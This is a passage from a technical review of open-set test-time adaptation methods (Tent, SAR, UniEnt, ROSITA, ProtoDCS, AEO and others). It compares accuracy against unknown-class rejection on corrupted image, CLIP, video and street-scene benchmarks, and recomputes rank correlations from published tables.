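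Some of the improvement over the source model comes from updating the normalization statistics, which requires no learning. Li and Shelhamer don't test this method alone, but Gao and colleagues' result with SVHN-C (84.20% accuracy and 80.40% AUROC) should carry over, because the method has no learned changes to reset. All eight adapted versions are 0.25 to 2.1 points more accurate than this baseline. But SAR's lead in AUROC shrinks to half a point when measured against it instead of the source model, whereas UniEnt's is still almost 7 points.

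### Ranking the methods

A rank correlation shows how closely the order of the methods by accuracy matches their order by AUROC. It is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If no values are tied, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of rows and d the difference between a row's two ranks. SoTTA, for example, ranks first of ten for accuracy and last for AUROC with SVHN-C, so its d is 9 and adds 81 to the sum. All ten rows together give a sum of 246 and a correlation of −0.49. With CIFAR-100-C as the unknown data, the correlation is −0.28.

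These correlations, like all others in this section, are calculated from the published tables and aren't reported in the papers. Excluding the two unadapted models makes them much stronger, at −0.93 with SVHN-C and −0.71 with CIFAR-100-C. The unadapted models have the lowest accuracies but not the highest AUROCs, so they don't fit the negative trend among the adapted ones.

The sample is too small to establish a general rule. With ten independent methods, a correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and these rows aren't independent. UniEnt and UniEnt+ are nearly the same method, and Tent and SAR each appear twice. With one row each for Tent, OSTTA, SoTTA, SAR and UniEnt, the correlation with SVHN-C is −0.7. Ranking also exaggerates small gaps, such as those between Tent, OSTTA and the two sigmoid versions, whose accuracies are within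 0.34 points of each other.

Still, the adaptation methods show nothing like the positive correlations of 0.63 and 0.88 that Vaze and colleagues found among classifiers trained with labels. Higher accuracy after adaptation does not indicate that a method will also be good at rejecting unknown classes.

### Moving the threshold or separating the images better

Any classifier that can reject inputs has to trade acceptance against rejection. With entropy as the score, UniEnt classifies 84.65% of the known images correctly if it accepts everything, including all the house numbers, which are the unknown images. At the threshold with the highest mixed accuracy, it rejects 89.54% of the house numbers, but its known-class accuracy falls to 65.22%. Li and Shelhamer call this a clear trade-off, and anyone who deploys the model has to choose a threshold. The model's predictions are the same at both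 thresholds, so the drop of 19 percentage points comes from the choice of threshold rather than from adaptation.

The choice of score can have a similar effect. At its best entropy threshold, SAR has a known-class accuracy of 66.08% and rejects 78.50% of the house numbers. At its best threshold on the largest probability, its known-class accuracy is 72.25% and it rejects 66.51%. Rejection accuracy thus differs by 12 points between two uses of the same adapted model, while mixed accuracy differs by only 3 points.

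Comparing models' rejection accuracies at similar known-class accuracies shows which model better separates known from unknown images. For each method, the table uses whichever of the two scores brings known-class accuracy closer to 70%.

| Method | Score | Known-class accuracy | Rejection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoTTA | Entropy | 72.98% | 43.97% |
| Tent | Entropy | 70.19% | 59.79% |
| OSTTA | Entropy | 69.43% | 65.24% |
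| SAR | Largest probability | 72.25% | 66.51% |
| Tent with sigmoid outputs | Largest probability | 69.88% | 79.67% |
| UniEnt | Largest probability | 70.84% | 84.08% |

UniEnt is better than Tent on both measures, and it rejects 24 percentage points more of the house numbers. Tent's AUROC is too low for it to match this result by changing the threshold on the same score. The six methods rank in the same order by rejection accuracy and by AUROC.

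SoTTA is 1.6 points more accurate than UniEnt when neither rejects anything. When both have to reject unknown images, SoTTA still classifies about 2 points more of the known images correctly, but it accepts 56% of the unknown house numbers as known, compared with 16% for UniEnt.

### Losses that OSCR and AUROC can hide

With CIFAR-100-C as the unknown data, Tent lowered AUROC from 77.61% to 77.02% but raised OSCR from 68.26% to 70.61%. OSCR counts a known image only if it is classified correctly, so the gain in accuracy outweighed the slightly worse ranking of known images above unknown ones.

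The published figures allow a closer look. Let A be the accuracy when the model accepts everything. Let a be the probability that a correctly classified known image ranks above an unknown one, and let b be the same probability for a misclassified known image. Then

OSCR = A · a, and AUROC = A · a + (1 − A) · b.

Solving for a and b gives the values in the middle columns of the next table. These values are approximate because the published figures are averages over fifteen corruptions. In the ImageNet-C rows, half the images belong to unknown classes and come from ImageNet-O-C.

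| Model and data | Accuracy | Correct images above unknown ones (a) | Misclassified images above unknown ones (b) | AUROC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, CIFAR-10-C / CIFAR-100-C | 81.74% | 83.5% | 51.2% | 77.61% | 68.26% |
| Tent, CIFAR-10-C / CIFAR-100-C | 87.23% | 80.9% | 50.2% | 77.02% | 70.61% |
| Source model, ImageNet-C / ImageNet-O-C | 18.2% | 65.9% | 38.5% | 43.5% | 12.0% |
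| OSTTA, ImageNet-C / ImageNet-O-C | 38.3% | 60.1% | 32.4% | 43.0% | 23.0% |

AUROC understates the loss. With Tent, correctly classified images ranked above unknown ones 2.6 points less often than with the source model, but AUROC fell by only 0.6 points because Tent left fewer misclassified images, which usually rank lower. The effect is stronger on ImageNet-C. With OSTTA, correctly classified and misclassified known images each ranked above unknown ones about 6 points less often, yet AUROC was almost unchanged because the number of correctly classified images more than doubled.

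Rejection can therefore get worse while AUROC stays the same, if accuracy has risen. With CIFAR-100-C as the unknown data, OSTTA and SoTTA matched the source model's AUROC almost exactly, but their values of a were 81.7% and 82.8%, below the source model's 83.5%. UniEnt's was 86.4%, so its improvement doesn't come only from more correct answers.

### Near and far unknown classes

Li and Shelhamer compare each method's accuracy on known classes with no unknown images, with near ones and with far ones.

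| Method | No unknown images | Near (CIFAR-100-C) | Far (SVHN-C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 87.93% | 87.23% | 85.27% |
| OSTTA | 87.69% | 86.71% | 85.11% |
| SoTTA | 87.68% | 86.87% | 86.26% |
| SAR | 86.50% | 86.93% | 85.49% |
| UniEnt | 83.84% | 85.61% | 84.65% |
| UniEnt+ | 84.74% | 85.52% | 84.44% |

Near unknown images harmed accuracy less than far ones for every method. UniEnt, UniEnt+ and SAR were more accurate with near unknown images than with none. Li and Shelhamer suggest that learning from similar images may transfer to the known classes, or at least not interfere with them. Rafi and colleagues make a similar argument for LU-OSTTA, which deliberately learns from some unknown images.

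UniEnt's gain is more simply explained by its filter, which still divides each batch in two when there are no unknown images and so lowers accuracy in that case. UniEnt also gained 0.8 points from images of house numbers, which are unlikely to help a model much with recognizing animals and vehicles. SAR doesn't divide batches this way, so its gain of 0.4 points is better evidence for transfer, though it is small. SAR may also have had more updates when unknown images were present. If Li and Shelhamer used batches of 200 images in all three tests, the 10,000 known images would fill 50 batches on their own and 100 when half of each batch is unknown, giving SAR twice as many updates before each reset.

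Unknown images did not improve any method's accuracy on ImageNet-C. OSTTA's accuracy fell from 40.61% to 38.30% with the near set, ImageNet-O-C, and to 35.24% with the far set, which contains textures. UniEnt's fell from 37.30% to 35.48% with the near set and 34.36% with the far set. The sigmoid version of Tent was the only method that lost more accuracy with the near set than with the far set, but its accuracy was below 10% in all three tests.

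In the paper's tables, Tent and SoTTA rejected near unknown images (CIFAR-100-C) more accurately than house numbers, although near images ought to be harder to reject and the paper states that rejection accuracy was lower with them for all methods. At the best entropy threshold, Tent rejected 63.91% of the CIFAR-100-C images and 59.79% of the house numbers, while SoTTA rejected 63.45% and 43.97%. Tent, OSTTA and SoTTA also had higher AUROCs with CIFAR-100-C. The other seven rows, including both unadapted models, followed the expected pattern.

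The unadapted softmax model separated known classes from unknown ones almost equally well for both unknown sets, with AUROCs of 77.61% for CIFAR-100-C and 77.89% for SVHN-C. The AUROCs of the eight adapted versions spanned 19 points with SVHN-C but only 5 with CIFAR-100-C. SoTTA lowered AUROC by 10 points with SVHN-C but did not lower it with CIFAR-100-C, while UniEnt raised it by 9 points with SVHN-C and 4 with CIFAR-100-C.

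This is consistent with similar images, such as house numbers, strongly influencing one another during adaptation. CIFAR-100-C images are more varied and share features with the known classes. A benchmark that uses only house numbers therefore probably exaggerates both the damage from entropy minimization and the benefit of methods that counteract it.

### The same methods without resets

Gao and colleagues also tested Tent, OSTTA, UniEnt and UniEnt+ on CIFAR-10-C with SVHN-C. They almost certainly used the same network, so the main known difference is that they never reset the model. Each cell gives accuracy and AUROC in percent.

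| Method | Reset after each corruption (Li and Shelhamer) | Never reset (Gao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 81.74 / 77.89 | 81.73 / 77.89 |
| Tent | 85.26 / 70.02 | 79.38 / 65.39 |
| OSTTA | 85.13 / 74.48 | 84.44 / 72.74 |
| UniEnt | 84.64 / 87.22 | 84.31 / 92.28 |
| UniEnt+ | 84.45 / 87.43 | 84.03 / 93.18 |

The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC over these five rows is −0.7 with resets and +0.3 without. Tent accounts for most of the change because its accuracy drops from the highest to the lowest, while its AUROC is the lowest in both columns. UniEnt and UniEnt+ benefited from longer runs without resets, gaining 5 to 6 points of AUROC and losing about 0.4 points of accuracy.

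The full tables also give different answers depending on the benchmark.

| Known / unknown data | Experiments | Resets | Rank correlation, all rows | Rank correlation, adapted rows only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C / SVHN-C | Li and Shelhamer | Yes | −0.49 | −0.93 |
| CIFAR-10-C / CIFAR-100-C | Li and Shelhamer | Yes | −0.28 | −0.71 |
| ImageNet-C / ImageNet-O-C | Li and Shelhamer | No | +0.20 | +0.18 |
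| CIFAR-10-C / SVHN-C | Gao and colleagues | No | +0.37 | +0.27 |
| CIFAR-100-C / SVHN-C | Gao and colleagues | No | +0.47 | +0.31 |

The correlations are all positive without resets and all negative with them. Resets may not be the whole explanation, because the two papers also test different methods and none of the positive correlations is strong. But resets plausibly matter, since a model damaged by long adaptation is poor at both classifying known classes and rejecting unknown ones. A few such models in a table are enough to produce a positive correlation.

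Li and Shelhamer don't test CoTTA, but Gao and colleagues do, on CIFAR-10-C. After one round of corruptions, it had both the highest accuracy (85.77%) and the best rejection (85.89% AUROC) of the methods without UniEnt's additions. After ten rounds, its accuracy had fallen to 35.90% and its AUROC to 47.27%.

### Whether the finding was new

Li and Shelhamer write that their analysis shows "for the first time" that current open-set methods struggle to balance accuracy and rejection, and that these methods filter unknown images imperfectly. The first half of this claim is too strong, because Gao and colleagues had already observed in 2024 that unknown images in the stream harm both classification and detection, and that earlier studies had paid too little attention to this. Gao and colleagues' tables also show accuracy and rejection conflicting on CIFAR-10-C, where OSTTA was more accurate than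 the source model but had a lower AUROC.

Unlike Gao and colleagues' study, the benchmark includes SoTTA and SAR, pairs each known set with both near and far unknown sets, and measures how well each method's own filter works. Its claim to be first is better supported for its measurements of the filters.

### Tent's collapse on ImageNet-C

On ImageNet-C, Tent's accuracy is 5.6% in Li and Shelhamer's benchmark and 45.82% in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, the ROSETTA paper. Both evaluations mix ImageNet-C with an equal number of images from ImageNet-O-C, use batches of 64 and never reset the model.

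Tent and SoTTA both collapsed during long adaptation on known classes alone, so unknown images are not the main reason for the gap. Without unknown images, Tent still reached only 9.64% in Li and Shelhamer's tests, compared with 45.93% in the ROSETTA experiments. SoTTA reached 6.78% under the same condition.

One likely reason is that the source models differed. Li and Shelhamer's standard ResNet-50 was less accurate than the AugMix version in the ROSETTA experiments (18.2% against 28.21%), so entropy minimization had more mistakes to reinforce.

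The learning rate may also differ. The ROSETTA paper states that Tent used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, but its four results for Tent on ImageNet-C are identical to those of Gao and colleagues, who used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a rate of 0.00025. It also states that its baseline results come from UniEnt's official code, so the 45.82% probably comes from SGD at the lower rate. Li and Shelhamer don't state a learning rate for Tent on ImageNet-C. A third possibility is that Gao and colleagues ran Tent with the marginal-entropy term that appears in their formula for the usual loss. OSTTA and UniEnt, which both include this term, kept 38.3% and 35.5% accuracy in Li and Shelhamer's tests.

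One could look for the cause by running Tent on both source models with the same loss and learning rate. Without that test, Tent's AUROC of 42.7% on ImageNet-C is weak evidence about the conflict between accuracy and rejection, because it comes from a model that can hardly classify.

### Why AUROC falls below chance

Even before adaptation, the standard ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 43.5% on ImageNet-C with ImageNet-O-C, largely because of misclassified known images. These made up 82% of the known images and ranked above unknown images only about 39% of the time. The correctly classified 18% ranked above unknown images about 66% of the time.

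The choice of unknown images probably also contributes to the low AUROC. ImageNet-O contains photographs of unfamiliar objects that were selected because a ResNet-50 had confidently assigned each of them to an ImageNet class, so a low AUROC for another ResNet-50 is expected. With corrupted textures as the unknown data, the unadapted model in Lee, Lee and Lee's tests had an AUROC of 71.55%.

Results from a different architecture suggest that this selection isn't the main cause, at least after heavy corruption. Before adaptation, DeiT-Base, the transformer Gao and colleagues tested, had an AUROC of 56.01%, higher than the ResNet-50's. But its correctly classified images ranked above unknown ones only about 64% of the time, slightly less often than the ResNet-50's did. Its AUROC was higher because it classified more of the known images correctly (57%) and its misclassified images ranked somewhat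 higher.

### ImageNet-R

In the ImageNet-R test, the known images are mostly artworks and the unknown ones are photographs from ImageNet-O. Li and Shelhamer restricted the model's output to the 200 known classes.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 43.76% | 50.78% | 31.21% |
| OSTTA | 41.33% | 50.86% | 29.36% |
| Tent | 40.96% | 51.41% | 29.23% |
| UniEnt+ | 40.05% | 43.04% | 26.07% |
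| SAR | 39.48% | 45.96% | 26.42% |
| UniEnt | 39.45% | 39.16% | 24.46% |
| SoTTA | 38.77% | 78.01% | 31.76% |

SoTTA, the worst method at rejecting house numbers, is by far the best here, and UniEnt has dropped to the bottom of the table. The six methods that appear in both tests rank in nearly opposite order by AUROC, with a rank correlation of −0.94. SoTTA also went from the highest accuracy to the lowest, so in each test it ranks first on one measure and last on the other. SAR with group normalization, which isn't in the table, had the lowest AUROC of all, 26.27%.

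SoTTA and EATA are 27 points apart in AUROC, but the gap in OSCR is again much smaller, only half a point, because EATA classified more images correctly.

Image style may explain UniEnt's failure. Its filter relies on class prototypes learned from photographs, and a photograph of an unknown object may match them better than a drawing of a known one. The filter would then mistake many unknown objects for known ones and vice versa, so UniEnt would make the model more confident about photographs of unknown objects and less confident about drawings of known ones. UniEnt's AUROC is 12 points lower than Tent's, which fits this explanation. So does Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that a classifier's largest logit tends to be lower for renditions of known classes than for ordinary photographs.

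Li and Shelhamer don't explain SoTTA's high AUROC. The difference in style between the known and unknown images may explain it better than an ability to recognize new classes. A test with drawings and toys of unknown classes would remove this difference. They also give no result for the unadapted model on ImageNet-R, so the table doesn't show which methods improved rejection and which harmed it.

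The relation between accuracy and AUROC is just as unstable on ImageNet-R. The rank correlation is −0.41 over all ten rows, but +0.61 when SoTTA and the two sigmoid versions are left out.

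## Vision-language models, video and street scenes

Nearly all the results so far come from classifiers trained on a fixed set of classes and tested on artificially corrupted photographs. A few groups have tried open-set adaptation on other models and data. In their experiments, the same method can improve both accuracy and rejection on one dataset and worsen both on another.

### How CLIP classifies

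CLIP is a vision-language model with an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on image-text pairs from the web to give matching images and texts similar vectors. *Efficient Open Set Single Image Test Time Adaptation of Vision Language Models* (Sreenivas and Biswas, 2024) explains how to use it as a classifier without further training. The text encoder computes a vector for each class from a phrase such as "A photo of a cat", and the image encoder computes one for the image. CLIP predicts the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. Dividing the similarities by a small number, the temperature, and applying softmax gives class probabilities.

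Suppose an image has similarities of 0.28 to "cat", 0.24 to "dog" and 0.22 to "truck". At a temperature of 0.01, "cat" gets a probability of 0.98. An image of a house number with similarities of 0.20, 0.16 and 0.14 also gets 0.98 for "cat", because softmax depends only on the differences between the similarities. The highest similarity still differs between the two images, at 0.28 and 0.20, and several open-set methods for CLIP use it as the rejection score.

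CLIP's known classes are whichever ones the user lists, whereas an ordinary classifier's are fixed. If the list contains only cats, dogs and trucks, a porcupine is unknown until the user adds the word "porcupine". CLIP's training data probably included porcupines and house numbers, so Sreenivas and Biswas call the listed classes "desired" and all others "undesired". Rejection is still necessary because CLIP can only choose from the list, and nobody can list every object in advance.

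### Learning from one image at a time

Sreenivas and Biswas's method, ROSITA, adapts CLIP to a stream of single images:

1. It takes the image's highest similarity to any class name as its score.
2. It splits the last 512 scores into two groups at the threshold that keeps the variation within the groups smallest.
3. It accepts the image if its score reaches the threshold and rejects it otherwise.
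4. It treats the image as reliable if its score is above the mean of the upper group or below the mean of the lower one. It stores the features of reliable images in two banks, one for known images (five per class) and one for unknown images (64 in total).
5. It updates the model if the image is reliable.

If the mean scores are 0.28 for the known group and 0.20 for the unknown group, and the threshold is 0.24, ROSITA learns from an image scoring 0.30 as known and from one scoring 0.18 as unknown. It accepts an image scoring 0.25 as known but doesn't learn from it.

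For a reliable known image, ROSITA trains the model on its own predicted label. A contrastive loss also pulls the image's features toward the most similar stored images with the same predicted class and away from the most similar stored unknown ones. For a reliable unknown image, the contrastive loss pulls the features toward the most similar stored unknown images and away from the most similar stored known ones. ROSITA updates only the image encoder's layer-normalization parameters and keeps the class-name vectors fixed.

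The next table gives known-class accuracy, rejection accuracy and AUROC in percent. The known images are CIFAR-10-C images with artificial snow, and the unknown images are handwritten digits from MNIST.

| Losses in use | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain CLIP) | 60.82 / 99.77 / 91.91 | 55.67 / 99.90 / 91.27 |
| Predicted labels only | 68.36 / 99.30 / 95.29 | 48.42 / 95.76 / 81.07 |
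| Contrastive loss on unknown images only | 66.60 / 99.68 / 98.61 | 67.81 / 99.99 / 99.39 |
| All losses | 72.81 / 99.74 / 99.10 | 71.73 / 99.98 / 99.44 |

Training on predicted labels alone raised accuracy and AUROC on CIFAR-10-C but lowered both on ImageNet-R. Sreenivas and Biswas attribute the decline to unknown images being misidentified as reliable known ones, an error that is more likely with 200 classes than with ten. Training only on unknown images raised known-class accuracy on both datasets, by 12 points on ImageNet-R.

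These accuracies count a wrongly rejected known image as an error, so much of the gain may come from fewer wrong rejections. Plain CLIP rejected nearly every digit, but it also rejected many known images. When CLIP accepted everything, it classified about 74% of the images correctly on both datasets, slightly more than ROSITA did with rejection. ROSITA clearly improved the separation of known from unknown images. The paper doesn't give ROSITA's accuracy without rejection, so it is unclear whether ROSITA also got better at telling the known classes apart.

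Entropy minimization alone can improve CLIP's classification when there are no unknown images. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10-C, Sreenivas and Biswas applied it only to confident predictions and updated the layer-normalization parameters after every image. Accuracy rose to 84.58%, but with a learning rate ten times higher it dropped to 11.69%, close to chance.

### When the first guesses are poor

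Digits are easy to recognize as unknown, especially since only the known images are corrupted. With corrupted CIFAR-100 images as the unknown data, ROSITA raised AUROC on CIFAR-10-C only from 82.57% to 82.99%.

It can fail badly even with digits. The next table shows CLIP's results before and after adaptation on CIFAR-100-C. The last column is the harmonic mean of known-class accuracy and rejection accuracy.

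| Corruption of the known images | AUROC | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 93.08% → 98.93% | 48.17% → 55.49% |
| Snow | 77.78% → 96.07% | 48.39% → 57.34% |
| Impulse noise | 70.48% → 36.47% | 25.08% → 20.98% |
| JPEG compression | 50.88% → 29.10% | 32.27% → 22.83% |

ROSITA helped where CLIP already separated known from unknown images fairly well and did harm when separation was poor. This fits how the method works, because if many digits score above the upper mean, they enter the bank of known images, and the contrastive loss then pulls other digits toward them. But the starting AUROC doesn't fully predict the result. On CIFAR-10-C with JPEG compression, ROSITA raised AUROC from 68.16% to 81.83%, although the starting value was lower than the one for impulse noise in the table.

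### Checking each image twice

*ProtoDCS* (Luo, Ou and colleagues, 2026) leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and adapts only the class prototypes. Each class has a text prototype, computed from its name, and a visual prototype, the average of up to five stored image features. The method gives each image an openness score, equal to 1 minus its highest similarity to any class name, and compares it with the last 100 scores. If the score is among the lowest 30%, the method may store the image's feature. If it is among the lowest 60%, the method takes one trial gradient step on temporary copies of the prototypes and recomputes the score.

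The second check fits two normal distributions to the recent scores, much as UniEnt's filter does. If the image probably belongs to the known group, the method uses it to update the prototypes permanently. Otherwise it discards the trial update.

The first check is loose for the streams in the paper's CIFAR tests, which contain 10,000 known images and 26,032 house numbers for each corruption. Only 28% of the images are known, so if the stream is well mixed, more than half of the 60% that get a trial update must be house numbers, which the second check has to reject.

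The trial update's loss treats the logits as evidence, as COME does, and so penalizes both a lack of evidence and evidence divided among classes. When Luo and colleagues replaced this loss with plain entropy minimization on CIFAR-100-C, accuracy fell from 37.62% to 36.42% and AUROC from 76.56% to 75.31%.

The main results are below, with accuracy and AUROC in percent. The CIFAR sets are paired with house numbers as the unknown images, and Tiny-ImageNet-C is paired with ImageNet-O-C. TPT adjusts the text prompt for each image by minimizing entropy, and DPE updates text and visual prototypes without checking for unknown classes.

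| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, not adapted | 66.39 / 81.63 | 37.14 / 55.42 | 29.66 / 51.50 |
| Tent | 61.96 / 80.66 | 33.03 / 67.45 | 28.92 / 62.50 |
| TPT | 64.50 / 79.06 | 34.39 / 42.18 | 28.72 / 37.56 |
| DPE | 64.00 / 86.38 | 37.35 / 74.01 | 29.78 / 58.49 |
| UniEnt with EATA | 62.45 / 90.32 | 34.57 / 71.20 | 29.54 / 61.36 |
| ProtoDCS | 67.98 / 95.59 | 37.62 / 76.70 | 31.21 / 58.32 |

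In Li and Shelhamer's CIFAR-10-C tests, Tent made an ordinary classifier more accurate but worse at rejection. On CLIP, it lowered accuracy on all three datasets, while AUROC rose by 12 points on CIFAR-100-C and 11 on Tiny-ImageNet-C. Accuracy and AUROC moved even further apart on a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, where Tent cut accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 41.17% to 21.40% but raised AUROC from 58.91% to 61.94%. TPT also minimizes entropy, but it lowered both accuracy and AUROC on every dataset with the main CLIP model.

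ProtoDCS was the most accurate method on all three datasets and had the highest AUROC on the two CIFAR sets. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, however, its AUROC was only the eighth best of twelve, and Tent's was the best. Across all twelve rows of the paper's tables, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.45 on CIFAR-10-C, 0.26 on CIFAR-100-C and −0.17 on Tiny-ImageNet-C, so accuracy was a poor guide to rejection. (These correlations are calculated from the published figures. They include a method called TDA, whose OSCR on the CIFAR sets is higher than its accuracy, so at least one of the two must be wrong or measured differently.)

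Luo and colleagues write that existing open-set methods don't carry over to vision-language models and describe UniEnt's improvement as marginal. But in their own CIFAR-10-C results, adding UniEnt to EATA raised accuracy from 59.76% to 62.45% and AUROC from 79.92% to 90.32%. In Sreenivas and Biswas's experiments, however, UniEnt had almost no effect, raising AUROC on CIFAR-10-C with digits from 91.91% to 91.98%. They suggest that UniEnt works better with batches, where it can learn from known and unknown images in the same update.

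Filtering does not seem to reduce ProtoDCS's accuracy much when there is nothing to reject. On ImageNet and four variants without unknown classes, its average accuracy was 65.69%, compared with 65.93% for DPE and 59.11% for plain CLIP.

Other groups also work on this kind of model. *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies adaptation to noisy test data. Peng, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *OOD-Barrier*, address open-set streams of single images. They say existing methods struggle with these streams because such methods often rely on batches. Fu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, learn prompts from unlabeled data that includes unknown classes, and they identify unreliable predicted labels as a weakness of earlier methods.

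### Video with sound

Dong, Chatzi and Fink (2025), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-Aware Optimization*, adapt models that recognize actions from video and sound. They first compared the average entropy of predictions on known and unknown clips without adaptation. The larger the gap between the two, the better the model rejected unknown clips. This is expected because their rejection score is the largest probability, which is usually low when entropy is high. Still, it suggests that adaptation should aim to widen the gap. Tent fails to do this because it lowers the entropy of predictions on all clips.

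Their method, AEO, gives each clip a weight

W = tanh(β(H − α)),

where H is the entropy of the prediction divided by its maximum, α a threshold and β a setting for how sharply the weight changes around it. The loss is −H · W. With α = 0.5 and β = 4, a clip with an entropy of 0.2 has a weight of −0.83, and AEO makes the model more confident about it. A clip at 0.9 has a weight of 0.92, and AEO makes the model less confident. At 0.55 the weight is only 0.20, so a doubtful clip has little effect. This holds if the method treats W as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. If the gradient also passed through W, the boundary between lowering and raising entropy would fall from 0.5 to about 0.3.

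AEO also compares the model's predictions from the picture alone and from the sound alone. It brings the two predictions closer together when entropy is low and pushes them apart when entropy is high, so that they conflict for an unknown clip.

*Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* includes a test on video clips. The known classes are seven actions, such as eating, swimming and running, performed by humans, animals or cartoon characters. The unknown clips show kitchen actions from the EPIC-Kitchens dataset. A model trained on one kind of performer adapts to another, and the paper reports accuracy and AUROC, both in percent, for four of these changes of performer.

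| Method | Humans to animals | Humans to cartoons | Cartoons to animals | Cartoons to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 57.28 / 45.90 | 38.79 / 22.49 | 67.88 / 70.81 | 61.36 / 67.72 |
| Tent | 57.51 / 65.63 | 41.64 / 47.25 | 66.78 / 63.56 | 62.94 / 65.22 |
| UniEnt | 60.15 / 64.02 | 40.99 / 31.86 | 67.55 / 79.28 | 66.26 / 76.11 |
| AEO | 59.93 / 75.09 | 44.21 / 60.34 | 65.89 / 74.73 | 64.24 / 79.42 |
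| AEO with ROSETTA's losses | 59.93 / 78.16 | 44.49 / 63.44 | 67.66 / 77.74 | 66.69 / 82.26 |

Tent improved both accuracy and AUROC for the models trained on humans. For the model trained on cartoons, it lowered both when the new performers were animals. When they were humans, it raised accuracy but lowered AUROC. Tent raised AUROC where the source model's was below chance and lowered it where it was above.

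The unknown clips may explain the poor starting values. They show people in kitchens, so they may be more similar to the human videos the model was trained on than the known clips, in which animals or cartoon characters perform the actions. When the known clips were cartoons, the source model was more confident on the unknown clip in more than three quarters of all pairs of one known and one unknown clip. As on ImageNet-R, the test then measures rejection of an unfamiliar style as well as of unfamiliar classes.

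UniEnt's performance also depended on the source domain. In adaptation from humans to cartoons, its AUROC was 15 points below Tent's, but from cartoons to animals, it had the highest AUROC in the table. Dong and colleagues point out that UniEnt relies on good source features to detect unknown classes.

AEO raised AUROC over the source model in all four cases and accuracy in three. Adding ROSETTA's angular and norm losses to AEO raised AUROC by about 3 more points in each case and accuracy by up to 2.5 points, and never lowered accuracy. In the shift from cartoons to animals, however, the source model still had the best accuracy.

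### Street scenes

In semantic segmentation, where every pixel gets a class, researchers don't need to add unknown images, because real streets already contain objects, such as guardrails, outside the training classes. Known and unknown pixels also come from the same camera in the same weather, so they are harder to tell apart by style than artworks and photographs are.

The usual score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), measures overlap for the known classes only. Lee and colleagues report that adding OSTTA's filter to Tent raised mIoU by 11.69 points. The gain averaged only 2.9 points when they compared OSTTA's filter with a perfect one on three street-scene datasets.

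The ROSETTA paper takes a model trained on Cityscapes and tests it on ACDC, a set of street scenes in bad conditions. The test makes a single pass over 400 images for each condition and treats pixels without a class label, called void pixels, as unknown. The table gives mIoU in percent.

| Method | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 69.17 | 40.70 | 58.68 | 57.16 |
| Tent with UniEnt | 69.13 | 40.60 | 58.68 | 57.02 |
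| Tent with ROSETTA | 69.24 | 40.71 | 58.92 | 57.41 |

ROSETTA improved on Tent by at most 0.25 points, and UniEnt lowered Tent's score by at most 0.14. The table has no results for an unadapted model, so it doesn't show whether Tent itself helped.

The mIoU result also doesn't test rejection. Standard scoring leaves out void pixels, so labelling an unknown obstacle as road doesn't lower a model's score. Better rejection could affect mIoU only indirectly, for example by keeping unknown pixels from corrupting the updates. The ROSETTA paper presents the result as evidence that its method works in real driving conditions, but the table contains no evidence about how the method handles unknown objects, which is the part that matters most for safety.

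Dong and colleagues designed a street-scene test that measures rejection, using camera and laser-scanner data from the nuScenes dataset, with shifts from day to night and from the United States to Singapore. They treat all vehicles as unknown and report AUROC and FPR95 for them, along with the overlap score for the known classes. The training images contain vehicles, but with their labels removed. The model may therefore have learned what vehicles look like as part of the scene, which could make them easier or harder to reject than an obstacle it has never seen.
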